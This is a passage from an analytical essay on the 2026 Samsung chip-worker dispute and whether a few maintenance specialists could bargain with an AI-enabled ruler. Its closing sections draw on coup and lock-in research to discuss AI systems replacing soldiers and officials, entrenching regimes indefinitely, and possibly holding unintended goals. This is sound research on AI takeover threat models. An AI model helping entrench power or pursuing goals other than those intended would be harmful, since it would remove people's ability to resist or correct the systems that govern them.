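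Samsung's chip workers therefore had marketplace power before they made any threats, because a rival was hiring them at much higher pay. They asked for a 7 per cent pay rise, an end to the cap and 15 per cent of the chip division's operating profit. Management offered roughly 13 per cent for 2026 but would not commit to a permanent change.

### One night in April

On 23 April the union held a rally at Samsung's Pyeongtaek plant, and many of the workers who attended skipped the night shift that followed. According to union figures reported by Jin for Reuters, output during that shift fell by 58 per cent in the foundry business, which makes chips to other companies' designs, and by 18 per cent in memory. Samsung declined to comment.

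*Memory Line Production Output Drops by 18%*, in The Asia Business Daily, reports that output fell 74 per cent on the worst-hit foundry line but only 3 per cent on the least affected memory line. The newspaper explains that a memory plant makes huge numbers of a few standard products and runs largely by itself once a line is stable, while a foundry may make hundreds of different designs at once and needs skilled people at many steps.

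The more automated lines thus held up better without their staff, at least for eight hours. Samsung also needed these lines most, since memory was its only profitable chip business at the time. But turnout may have differed between the lines, and one night is too short for many machines to break. An engineer quoted in TrendForce's *Samsung’s May Strike Seen Disrupting Up to 4% of DRAM Output* (2026) warned that equipment would gradually stop working if staffing fell, and that poor upkeep alone could cut memory output by 10 to 20 per cent. Automation may have let the memory plants run longer without staff while leaving them just as dependent on repair.

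### What a long strike might have cost

Estimates of the damage ran from less than 1 trillion won to 100 trillion won (about $67 billion). Industry observers cited in TrendForce's *Samsung Strike Seen Contained on Revenue Impact* (2026) gave the lowest estimate. They doubted that the union could coordinate enough people across sites and shifts to stop the plants. The industry minister gave the highest. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Junggwan* (2026), he said that a wafer spends more than five months in production, so a sudden halt could ruin months of unfinished work. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung union to press ahead with strike despite injunction, risk of fines* and Tom's Hardware reported figures in between.

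| Who made the estimate | What it assumed | Loss in won |
|---|---|---|
| Industry observers | Memory production slows by 5 per cent | Under 1 trillion of quarterly revenue |
| JPMorgan | 18 days of reduced production | More than 4 trillion of revenue |
| Kwon Seok-joon, Sungkyunkwan University | An 18-day strike | 10 to 17 trillion |
| The union | An 18-day strike | 20 to 30 trillion |
| Bank of Korea | A complete halt in production | 30 trillion |
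| Industry minister | All unfinished wafers spoil | Up to 100 trillion |

The lowest estimate is almost certainly too low. It was based on quarterly sales of around 23 trillion won, but the chip division had just made 53.7 trillion won in quarterly operating profit. The highest estimate would require Samsung to let every wafer in its plants spoil, although the company had several weeks' notice. The union wanted to look powerful and ministers wanted a reason to intervene, so neither had much reason to be cautious.

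Samsung used the notice to begin a "warm-down" on 14 May, a week before the deadline. In a warm-down, a plant takes in fewer new wafers and moves unfinished ones to a stable stage. According to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Begins Preemptive Strike Measures on May 14* (2026), the company took about 15,000 storage pods of wafers out of the transport system at Pyeongtaek and gave priority to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. The Financial News (2026) reported that Samsung had cut new wafers on some lines by about 30 per cent. The workers had therefore reduced Samsung's output before they went on strike. Restarting the lines after an 18-day stoppage might have taken another two or three weeks.

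Samsung's customers had a buffer too. World stocks of DRAM covered four to six weeks of demand, and analysts expected the strike to remove only 3 to 4 per cent of supply. A shortage could have helped Samsung by raising prices. The greater danger was losing customers to SK Hynix or the American company Micron. Those customers would be slow to return, because approving a new supplier's chips takes a long time. American telephone companies had faced the same threat in 1998, when their customers could by then switch to competitors.

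Samsung would have struggled to replace striking workers. Only about 5,000 people had joined its previous big strike, in July 2024, and TrendForce's April report noted that a walkout by 30,000 to 40,000 would be hard to cover. South Korean law also generally bars employers from bringing in outsiders to do strikers' work, so Samsung could not lawfully have hired newcomers to do it with AI guidance, however good that guidance was.

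### The staff who had to stay

Three days before the deadline, a court in Suwon allowed the strike but ordered the unions to keep some work going at normal staffing levels. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Court Partially Grants Samsung Electronics' Injunction to Prohibit Industrial Action*, the order covered disaster-prevention, exhaust and drainage systems, and any work that kept equipment from being damaged or wafers from spoiling. The court also banned the union from occupying key facilities, which is how the car workers had kept substitutes out. It refused Samsung's request to stop the unions from urging people to join the strike.

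Samsung had argued that about 7,000 of its 78,000 chip staff had to keep working during a strike. According to Kim (2026), in *'Maintain normal levels' in court ruling*, the unions replied that the wording of the court's order allowed weekend staffing, which would require fewer people. One lawyer quoted in The Financial News' *"Maintain Normal Staffing," Court Rules, but Union Vows to Push Ahead* (2026) thought the order amounted to a ban on striking in a chip plant. An official of the Federation of Korean Trade Unions thought it covered only certain tasks and did not prevent the strike.

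The order applied to the workers whose absence would have done the most harm, many of whom were presumably maintainers. Their importance strengthened the union's threat to strike, but it was also the court's reason for keeping them at work. The rest of the workforce could still have slowed production, so maintainers probably had the best chance of winning anything as members of a union much larger than the maintenance crew.

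The fines were small compared with the bonuses at stake. Each union faced a fine of 100 million won for every day it broke the order, so breaking it for 18 days would have cost about as much as three memory workers eventually stood to receive in bonuses that year. A union that broke the order might also have been held responsible for any accident that followed, which was a more serious risk.

### The deal

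Samsung accounts for about a quarter of South Korea's exports, and the government put pressure on both sides. On 17 May, Prime Minister Kim Min-seok warned that the government might use an emergency power to suspend the strike for 30 days, after which the dispute could go to binding arbitration. Governments had used this power only four times, and the last major case was 21 years earlier, according to *Government Hints at Invoking 'Last Resort' Emergency Mediation Authority* (The Asia Business Daily). *PM welcomes Samsung Electronics pay talks, warns of possible emergency arbitration* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports the union federation's objection that the size of the economic damage should not be enough to take away the right to strike.

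Official mediation had failed once, after a 17-hour session. On the afternoon of 20 May the labour minister, who had once led another union federation, stepped in to mediate in person. The two sides announced a deal at about 10.30 that night.

*Samsung strike averted but bonuses of $416,000 for some stoke concern* (Shim and Yang, 2026) sets out the main terms of the deal. For at least ten years, Samsung would pay about 10.5 per cent of its chip division's operating profit as special bonuses, in shares. It would owe nothing in a year when the division made less than 200 trillion won, or less than 100 trillion won from 2029 to 2035. A memory worker with a base salary of 80 million won could expect about 626 million won ($416,000) in bonuses in 2026. Workers can sell a third of the shares at once and the rest over two years. According to Quartz, a similar worker at SK Hynix could still expect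 more than 700 million won.

Almost 96 per cent of eligible members of the two unions that took part in the ballot voted, and 73.7 per cent of them accepted the deal. Samsung and the unions signed it on 27 May.

Heavy automation had not removed the workers' leverage, though it is unclear how much of that leverage came from the threat to stop the plants. Before the deal, management had offered a bonus pool of 10 per cent with a cap on payouts, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung strike averted as labor, management reach tentative deal*. The union got only half a percentage point more, but it made bigger gains by securing bonuses that have no cap and last for ten years.

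The size of the deal also suggests that Samsung wanted to do more than avoid a single strike. In any year up to 2028 when it pays the special bonuses, they will cost at least 21 trillion won, because the threshold for paying them is 200 trillion won. That is more than Kwon's estimate of the cost of the whole 18-day stoppage. Samsung also needed to stop its staff leaving for SK Hynix, and record profits meant it could afford to be generous. If demand for AI memory collapses, the bonuses will stop and so will much of the competition for chip workers.

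The dispute was also about money, which the two sides could divide in many ways. Nobody asked Samsung to stop supplying a customer or refuse a government order. The union could organise openly, set a date and rely on a labour minister who wanted a settlement.

### The union splits

The deal covered Samsung's chip staff but left out most of what its phone and appliance workers had hoped for. Memory workers stood to receive an average of about 567 million won in bonuses for 2026, while phone and appliance workers were to get about 6 million won in shares. Tech Times reports that roughly 18,000 people, mostly phone and appliance workers, left the union that had led the dispute. By 4 June the union had 58,270 members, over 6,000 fewer than it needed to keep its legal standing as the majority union.

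Another union, made up mainly of phone and appliance workers, had taken no part in the official ballot. In its own unofficial poll, members rejected the deal by 8,909 votes to 47. The union asked a court to suspend the agreement, but the court refused on 23 June (권, *법원, 삼성전자 DX노조 '임금협약 효력정지' 가처분 기각*, 2026). By November, labour officials said a sixth union was forming at the company (The Korea Herald, *Samsung Electronics faces push for sixth labor union amid alleged internal rifts*, 2026).

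Most of the people who left could not have stopped a chip line, so the union probably lost a smaller share of its workplace power than of its members. The split could still hurt it in the next dispute. South Korean law restricts hiring outsiders during a strike, but an employer can generally reassign its own staff. A phone worker who got about a hundredth of a chip worker's bonus might not mind filling in for one. That worker would be little use in a chip plant without AI guidance, but good guidance would give Samsung tens of thousands of potential substitutes already on its payroll.

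### Plans for plants without people

In June the technology site Wccftech presented Samsung's automation plans as a response to the dispute. Its article, *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* (Saleem, 2026), describes a platform that shares live production data with about 60 partners, mostly equipment suppliers, and feeds the same data to an AI system meant to run Samsung's plants. Saleem took these details from the Korean newspaper ETNews, which cited industry sources, according to DIGITIMES's *Samsung said to open fab data to suppliers in AI factory push*. Saleem doesn't attribute the aim of weakening the union to anyone at Samsung, so it is best read as the site's interpretation.

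The plan is also older than the dispute. SemiMedia's *Samsung plans to achieve full automation in fabs by 2030* (2024) described the goal of chip plants without human workers in January 2024, six months before the July strike. Samsung (2026) announced its official version on 28 February, during the pay dispute but before the April walkout. It said it would turn all its factories into "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030, with AI agents for predictive maintenance and repair, and humanoid robots on its production lines. Its stated aims were better quality, efficiency, productivity and safety. Samsung did not mention unions or promise to remove people altogether.

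Companies seldom announce that they want to weaken a union, so Samsung's silence proves little. The dispute did give it a new reason to automate sooner. Cutting jobs would save ordinary wages and, more importantly, reduce the risk of another strike. It would not lower the total cost of the special bonuses, which are a fixed share of profit. If Samsung dismissed half its chip workforce, the bonus for each remaining worker would roughly double. Those workers would have a financial reason to accept the cuts, which could make it harder for the union to resist them.

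The data-sharing platform could affect maintainers sooner than robots do. Some chip machines are too sensitive to ship out for repair, so the supplier has had to send a technician. With live data, the supplier can diagnose a fault from its own offices. During a strike, the supplier could also tell Samsung's managers what to do. Samsung would then depend less on the strikers' knowledge of the machine and more on its suppliers' experts, who might have bargaining power of their own.

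In March Yongho Song, who heads the AI centre in Samsung's chip division, described a system that detects a fault, diagnoses it and starts to respond. He said it cut the time needed to restore production to about a third of its previous level, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids... "Robots Inspect Equipment" [GTC 2026]* (2026). A video of the company's future plans showed a humanoid robot collecting parts and inspecting a machine. Two months later Samsung told the court in Suwon that it needed about 7,000 people just to keep its plants safe and its wafers from spoiling. Samsung had a reason to give a high number, but even if it needed only half as many people, its plants would be far from unmanned.

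### Concrete and cell cultures

In June, drivers who deliver ready-mixed concrete in South Korea went on strike. Chen (2026) reported in *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply* that construction of new Samsung and SK Hynix plants had stalled. The drivers had leverage without knowing anything about chips, because wet concrete sets within hours and building sites can't stockpile it. But they could delay only future chips, and a ruler who already had enough computers could wait for a new plant much more easily than for repairs to an existing one.

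Workers at Samsung Biologics, a sister company that makes medicines for other firms, had a stronger position in theory because its products come from living cells, which can spoil if left untended. About 2,800 workers struck for the first five days of May. A brokerage estimated the lost sales at roughly 150 billion won (Kim, 2026, *Court curbs Samsung Biologics union's second strike, expanding ban to 9 processes*). The union then planned a three-week strike from 26 October.

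An appeal court stopped most of the Samsung Bio union's second general strike ten days before it was due to start. South Korean law requires workers to continue tasks that keep materials and products from spoiling, even during a strike. In April a lower court had applied this to three production processes, mainly the finishing of nearly complete products. The appeal court extended it to any work that could lead to spoilage if done improperly, which covered all nine processes the company had listed. 전 (2026) reported a penalty of 20 million won for each breach in *법원, 삼성바이오 노조 2차 총파업 제동⋯쟁의 제한 공정 9개로 확대*.

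The court's order did not cover work on cells that the company thaws after a strike begins. The union's lawyer replied that the union cannot stop the company from thawing them, and doubted that workers could in practice stop work on some batches but not others (NewsTomato, *삼성바이오로직스 노조, 법원 파업 제동에 반발*, 2026). The union said it would appeal again, but postponed the strike and began a smaller one on 6 November with about 400 of its 4,000 members, from departments such as testing and logistics. Nam (2026), in *Samsung Biologics labor dispute drags on as union stages another strike*, judged the risk of serious disruption to be fairly low.

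Workers should have a great deal of leverage when a process can't wait, because the employer has almost no buffer. In this case, though, the lack of a buffer was the legal reason for making workers stay on the job. Unfinished wafers spoil too, so if courts took the same broad view of chip plants, a future strike at Samsung Electronics might have to exclude far more than 7,000 people. Such an order works only if people obey it, and the employer would still find it just as hard to do without a maintenance worker who was willing to break the law.

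### Moving know-how to Arizona

The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced processors, has shown how long it can take to build a skilled workforce in a new place. In July 2023 it delayed its first large plant in Arizona from 2024 to 2025, saying too few local workers knew how to install the machines. It sent experienced technicians from Taiwan, despite objections from local construction unions, and trained hundreds of American engineers at its Taiwanese plants, many for a year or more.

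The Arizona plant began volume production in late 2024. That October, the head of TSMC's American business said the plant's yield, the share of chips that work, was about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. TSMC's tacit knowledge could evidently be transferred, though slowly, because experts in Taiwan were willing to teach it. During a strike, they might refuse. But once the teaching is finished, a company with skilled crews in two countries can ask one to stand in for the other. Workers in Taiwan who taught the Americans may therefore have weakened their own bargaining power, even without AI.

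### Who maintains the data centres?

Companies have so far built data-centre robots mainly for narrow jobs, such as patrolling the aisles with sensors, moving drives or handling the plugs on optical cables. People still do most repairs to the power and cooling systems.

The people who can do this work are scarce in the United States. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that AI's growth will require between 63,000 and 140,000 more skilled tradespeople by 2030. Apprenticeships take four to five years, and training colleges struggle to find teachers because an electrician with data-centre experience can earn $80,000 to $120,000 a year on site but often only $50,000 to $70,000 teaching.

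These tradespeople have strong marketplace power for now, and an operator that dismissed a cooling crew would have trouble finding another. But the estimate mostly covers building data centres, which takes far more people than running them. When construction slows, many thousands of electricians and pipefitters who already know the equipment will be looking for work, and an operator could use them to replace a striking crew.

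## Can a small indispensable group bargain with a ruler?

Electricians and pipefitters are scarce today, but a regime could train more of them, and AI guidance might let it do so quickly. A ruler would have more trouble with workers whose skills AI guidance could not replace. Suppose newcomers guided by AI through headsets can do nearly all the repairs in a country's data centres and chip plants, but only about fifty specialists can fix the worst faults. Those specialists could certainly ask for more money, but it is much less clear that they could make a ruler withdraw an order.

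### What a stoppage costs

The cost of a strike also depends on how long the strikers can keep it up. A simple model with invented figures takes this into account:

**Damage = daily loss × (the shorter of holdout and replacement time − buffer)**

Holdout is how long the strikers can refuse to work before poverty, arrest or a change of heart sends them back. If the buffer is longer than the holdout or the replacement time, the machines never stop and the strike does no damage.

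Suppose the strikers can hold out for 90 days and the facilities can run for 30 days without them.

| Daily loss | Replacement time | Days of real stoppage | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 400 days | 60 | $3 billion |
| $50 million | 45 days | 15 | $750 million |
| $50 million | 25 days | 0 | Nothing |
| $200 million | 45 days | 15 | $3 billion |
| $200 million | 25 days | 0 | Nothing |

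AI can raise or lower the damage. Guidance lowers it by cutting replacement time. But handing policing and tax collection to AI raises it, because the regime then loses more each day its computers are down. In the fourth row, a fourfold rise in the daily loss fully offsets the fall in replacement time from 400 days to 45. In the last row, the same rise has no effect because the substitutes start work before the buffer runs out.

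Guidance could also improve for years without weakening the strikers. Cutting replacement time from 400 days to 100 would not help the ruler, because the strikers would give up after 90 days. They lose leverage only as replacement time falls from 90 days to 30. Workers who had seen several generations of headsets come and go might reasonably feel safe just before the one that weakened their position.

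How long strikers can hold out can matter just as much as how long it takes to replace them. If the police can force them back to work within 20 days, the strike does no damage, even if replacing them would take 400 days.

For the fifty specialists, the buffer includes the time until a fault occurs that newcomers can't fix. That might be a day or a year, so neither side would know beforehand how strong the specialists' threat was.

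### What a ruler can do about fifty people

The ruler's easiest response is to pay them well. Paying fifty specialists $1 million a year each would cost $50 million a year, as much as the ruler in the first example would lose in one day of stoppage.

Stalin took this approach with the scientists on the Soviet atomic bomb project. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led its scientific work, met him in January 1946. In his notes, Kurchatov (1946) records Stalin saying that the state could let several thousand people live "better than very well", with their own country houses and cars. At the same meeting, people questioned whether four leading physicists, including Pyotr Kapitsa, were working for the good of the country. Kapitsa had already left the project after quarrelling with Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw it, and he lost his institute later that year. He was one of the best physicists in the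 world, but the project had other leading physicists, and the Soviet Union tested its bomb in 1949 without him.

A ruler can also train a second team. If that cut replacement time from 400 days to 45, it would remove three-quarters of the damage in the example. But the specialists would have to teach their replacements or let an AI record them at work. The second team might also sympathise with the first, so a cautious ruler would keep the two apart.

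Stockpiling parts requires less help. If the ruler tripled the buffer to 90 days, a 90-day strike would do no damage, whatever the daily loss. But spare processors are expensive, and a ruler who wants more computing power will be tempted to switch them on. Spares are also of little use when nobody knows what is causing a fault.

A ruler could make it harder for specialists to plan with outsiders by housing them in a closed town and controlling their visitors. But each specialist would then spend all their time with the forty-nine others whose cooperation they needed for a strike, so the ruler would have to monitor the group closely as well. The specialists would also lose touch with the operators and ordinary repair crews who might have told them what was going wrong.

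Finally, a ruler can threaten the specialists' families. This mainly shortens the holdout and could end an open strike within hours. It is also the measure most likely to make a specialist want the regime to fall.

### Supporters a ruler can't replace

Political scientists have a theory of how much a ruler must give the people who keep him in power. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) distinguishes two groups. The selectorate is everyone who has a chance of becoming an essential supporter, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler currently needs. If members of the coalition defect to a rival and the ruler can't quickly replace them, the rival takes over.

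When a ruler depends on a small coalition, private benefits such as money or protection from the law are the cheapest way to keep it loyal. A ruler who needs millions of supporters can't afford to bribe each of them and does better by providing things that help everybody, such as public health or secure property rights.

The size of the selectorate determines how risky it is to defect. After Richard I of England died in 1199, only 197 barons and the pope had a say in choosing his successor. In the Soviet Union, almost any citizen had some chance of rising to prominence, so the leadership could easily replace a disloyal official. An official who backed a rival could expect to be just as easy for the rival to replace.

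*Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) models a supporter's chance of a lasting place under a new leader as the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. Suppose any ruler needs fifty maintainers and only sixty people can do the work. A maintainer who changes sides has about an 83 per cent chance of keeping the job under the new ruler. If AI guidance lets 50,000 people do the work, the chance falls to 0.1 per cent. Guidance would therefore make maintainers more loyal, even if they liked the ruler no better than before.

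The theory only partly fits maintenance workers. The essential supporters it describes have power because they can put someone else in charge. If there is no rival to support, technicians who stop work can only make the ruler poorer. They would have much more bargaining power if two generals were fighting for control and both needed the same data centres.

Even if the specialists were essential, the theory suggests that most people would gain little. A ruler who needs only fifty people can make them rich and neglect the rest. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also found that when governments face a threat of revolution, those with income that requires little work from citizens, such as oil revenue or foreign aid, tend to cut public goods and become more authoritarian, while those without it tend to provide more public goods and democratise. A government whose economy was run by AI and a few repairers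 would be more like one funded by oil than one funded by its people's taxes.

### Loyalty against competence

A ruler may also decide that very able specialists are too dangerous to employ. *Dictators and Their Viziers*, by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models this problem. A competent adviser is better at judging how serious a plot is, which helps the ruler survive but also helps the adviser recognise when a plot is likely to succeed and therefore worth joining. Rulers who feel vulnerable may prefer a mediocre adviser who can't tell which plots are likely to succeed. The political scientist Gehlbach calls the paper's model the first of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. He is working on a theory in which the adviser can also try to become the ruler.

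A specialist who knows which cooling loop protects the police computers could put them at risk by leaving it unrepaired. By Egorov and Sonin's reasoning, a ruler who fears this might replace her with someone less able and accept longer breakdowns. AI guidance would reduce the disruption from replacing her, as it would for any dismissal on suspicion.

In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two modellers called their work a "toy model", which gives a rough idea of how things work but is often no use for precise forecasts. The stoppage model has the same limit, so a ruler couldn't use either to work out how many specialists to keep.

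### Attendance and judgement

It is also hard to make workers pay attention by threatening them. Guards can make a technician come to work and turn a valve, but they can't easily make her notice that a pump is vibrating abnormally.

Economic historians have found a similar pattern in forced labour. *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (Fenoaltea, 1984) distinguishes work that mainly takes effort from work that mainly takes care, and uses the difference to explain when masters relied on pain and when they offered rewards. Pain works better for tasks that take effort, since an overseer can see whether someone is digging but may not find out for months that someone has pruned a vine badly. In the silver mines of colonial Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, forced workers carried and ground the ore, while free, skilled men cut it from the seam.

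AI guidance would make much of repair work depend less on care and more on effort. If the AI decides what to do and checks each step on camera, a conscript has to do little more than obey. The specialists' work would still require care, so a ruler would have more reason to reward them.

Nuclear weapons projects offer some evidence about experts under political pressure. Seven countries tried to build a bomb between the 1940s and the 1960s, and all succeeded, in an average of seven years. Of the ten attempts since 1970, only three had succeeded by 2013, in an average of seventeen years (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013, *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*). In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans blames rulers who undermined their scientists' professionalism. He writes that political meddling produced "bureaucratic sloth, corruption, and endless blame shifting" (quoted in Foreign Policy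 In Focus, *When Nuclear Weapons Programs Fail to Ripen*). After India's test in 1974, Yugoslavia's leader, Tito, ordered his generals to pursue a bomb, but they never delivered one.

China is the main contrast. Mao wanted a bomb just as badly, but the project's manager, Nie Rongzhen, was free to draw on his staff's nationalism and professional pride, and they succeeded after about five years, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013). So dictators can get good judgement from experts, at least if they let the experts work without interference. Gaurav Kampani, one of the roundtable's reviewers, was not convinced that meddling explains the failures. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, may also have made later projects harder.

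Some experts have even done excellent work as prisoners. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev developed one of the Soviet Union's best bombers of the Second World War in a prison design office. He and his colleagues worked under threat, but they could also hope that a good aircraft would get them released. Many of them also wanted their country to be able to defend itself, a motive that a technician repairing computers used to watch her neighbours might not share.

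Judgement is also easier to check in repair than in bomb design. A ruler may need years to discover that a weapons programme is failing, but can see at once whether a data centre is running again. The ruler can't see whether a specialist who says she hasn't found the fault is telling the truth. A second expert might be able to tell. With an AI good enough to diagnose the fault, the ruler could certainly find out, but would then hardly need the specialist.

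Pretending to be baffled might therefore be the safest way for a specialist to obstruct a regime. It could keep the police computers down for an extra week. But it can't win a concession, because the ruler doesn't know that anyone is asking for one. To bargain, the specialist would have to admit that she could make the repair and was refusing to, and the ruler would then know whose family to threaten.

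### Pay and political orders

A ruler can grant a pay rise without losing any power. Samsung's chip workers won their bonuses in a dispute of this kind. But a ruler may refuse to withdraw an order to arrest the opposition, believing that doing so would bring down the regime.

Suppose a strike by the specialists would cost $3 billion. A rational ruler would pay up to about that much to prevent it. But if he thinks carrying out the arrests is worth $10 billion, the threat of a strike will not stop the arrests. He would rather bear the strike, much as the American government accepted fewer flights to defeat the air traffic controllers. He could first offer each of the fifty specialists $20 million to drop the demand, for a total of $1 billion, and many people would find that offer hard to refuse.

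If any one specialist could make the repair alone, the ruler needs to persuade only one of them, so a strike works only if everybody refuses. Suppose each specialist has a 95 per cent chance of refusing and decides independently. All members of a group of fifty would refuse only about 8 per cent of the time, compared with about 81 per cent for a group of four. A small group is therefore more likely to hold together, although it is cheaper to bribe. Specialists with different skills are in a stronger position, because a repair that needs all of them fails if one refuses.

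Technicians who win a political demand could also find it harder to win another. A ruler who has withdrawn an order under pressure from fifty technicians knows whom to replace first. The ruler also learns this from a pay dispute, but may feel less need to replace well-paid specialists because their pay is a predictable expense.

A small group's best chance may lie in how other people react when the machines stop, which the stoppage model leaves out. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes the political scientist Naunihal Singh's theory that military coups succeed when soldiers come to expect that they will. Few soldiers want to fight their own side, so most wait to see who is winning. This is why plotters seize radio stations and announce that the old government has fallen. If the screens in every police station went dark and the specialists publicly refused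 to repair them, officers who had been waiting might decide that the regime was finished, even if the stoppage did little economic damage.

Davidson also mentions a coup in Ghana after which so many parts of society opposed the way the military governed that it handed power back to a more democratic government. The soldiers needed other people's cooperation to run the country. But he expects sufficiently powerful AI to replace both the officials and the soldiers whose cooperation such a ruler now needs. In an AI-enforced regime, there would be no officers to change sides during a blackout, and the specialists might be the last people whose refusal mattered.

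### A hold with an end date

The specialists' position would also be temporary. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) examines how an institution run by AI could last for millions of years. Past governments have fallen to rebellions partly because soldiers or security forces joined in or stood aside. If AI systems that shared the institution's goals replaced those soldiers and security forces, the institution could no longer lose power this way.

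The argument in *AGI and Lock-in* extends beyond soldiers. AI could do any task the institution needed to survive, including producing its energy and materials. People outside it could then no longer hurt it "by inaction", so strikes, which harm an employer only by inaction, would stop working. Outsiders would have to attack the institution, and it could protect itself by keeping copies of its software and stocks of everything important all over the world. *AI-Enabled Coups* makes a similar claim about strikes but explains the reasoning less fully.

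The conclusion depends on the strong assumption that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. For maintenance, that means full automation. The conclusion also assumes that someone has learned to give AI systems the intended goals and keep those goals from changing. Forethought thinks this is feasible with enough time and effort but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to do it. A ruler who replaced the last specialist with an AI that had the wrong goals would depend on that AI instead of the specialist.

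But a dominant ruler could make an institution this stable gradually, first securing the regime for a few decades and then extending that period. Some of the precautions would weaken maintainers' bargaining power long before robots could do their jobs. For example, if any one of three sites could run the police computer systems on its own, a crew that shut down one site would achieve very little.

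Suppose everyone knows that robots will replace the specialists in three years. The specialists' threat might be worth $3 billion in the second year and nothing in the fourth. The ruler would be tempted to make generous promises about the fourth year, but the specialists would have no reason to believe them.

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) models why European elites gave poor people the vote in the nineteenth century, knowing that they would use it to raise taxes on the rich. In the model, the poor can threaten a revolution only in some years. The elite can buy them off in those years, but will stop paying as soon as the danger has passed. If such years are common, the poor can expect the payments to resume soon, and money is enough to prevent a revolution. If they are rare, the elite cannot afford a large enough payment, so it extends the vote, which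 lets the poor go on taxing the rich after the threat has gone. Well-organised workers, who can threaten a revolution often, may therefore be less likely to win the vote.

The Nobel committee's background paper from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) uses the same commitment problem to explain why bad institutions persist. The problem is extreme for maintainers facing full automation, because they will permanently lose the ability to threaten anyone once it is complete. The model implies that they should ask for a lasting change in who holds power, since extra pay is a poor substitute.

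Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes that the elite can't take the vote back. They argue that it is hard to exclude people once they have the vote and have formed parties. It might be easy for an AI-enforced regime that needs no one's labour. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith object that the model doesn't let the elite buy off only some of the poor, which is what a ruler would try with fifty specialists.

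Temporary leverage could still help the specialists a great deal if they used it to get things the ruler couldn't take back. They could insist on money paid in advance into foreign accounts, or on safe passage abroad for political prisoners. They could also block an order that would be useless later, such as one to shut down the opposition's communications on the eve of an uprising. Even a delay might help if the ruler is old or has a strong rival. They would gain most by acting early, before the ruler had trained a second team or filled the storerooms.

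Maintainers might also demand a say over the AI itself. Forethought suggests that people who don't trust one another could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise between them. Maintainers could ask for a police AI that refused certain orders whoever gave them, and for a lasting right to inspect it. This would turn a few years of leverage into a lasting limit on the ruler. They would need to be sure that the AI had the goals they had agreed on, and that the ruler couldn't retrain it once the robots arrived. Because their expertise is in pumps and power supplies, they would need someone else to check this, someone outside the ruler's control.
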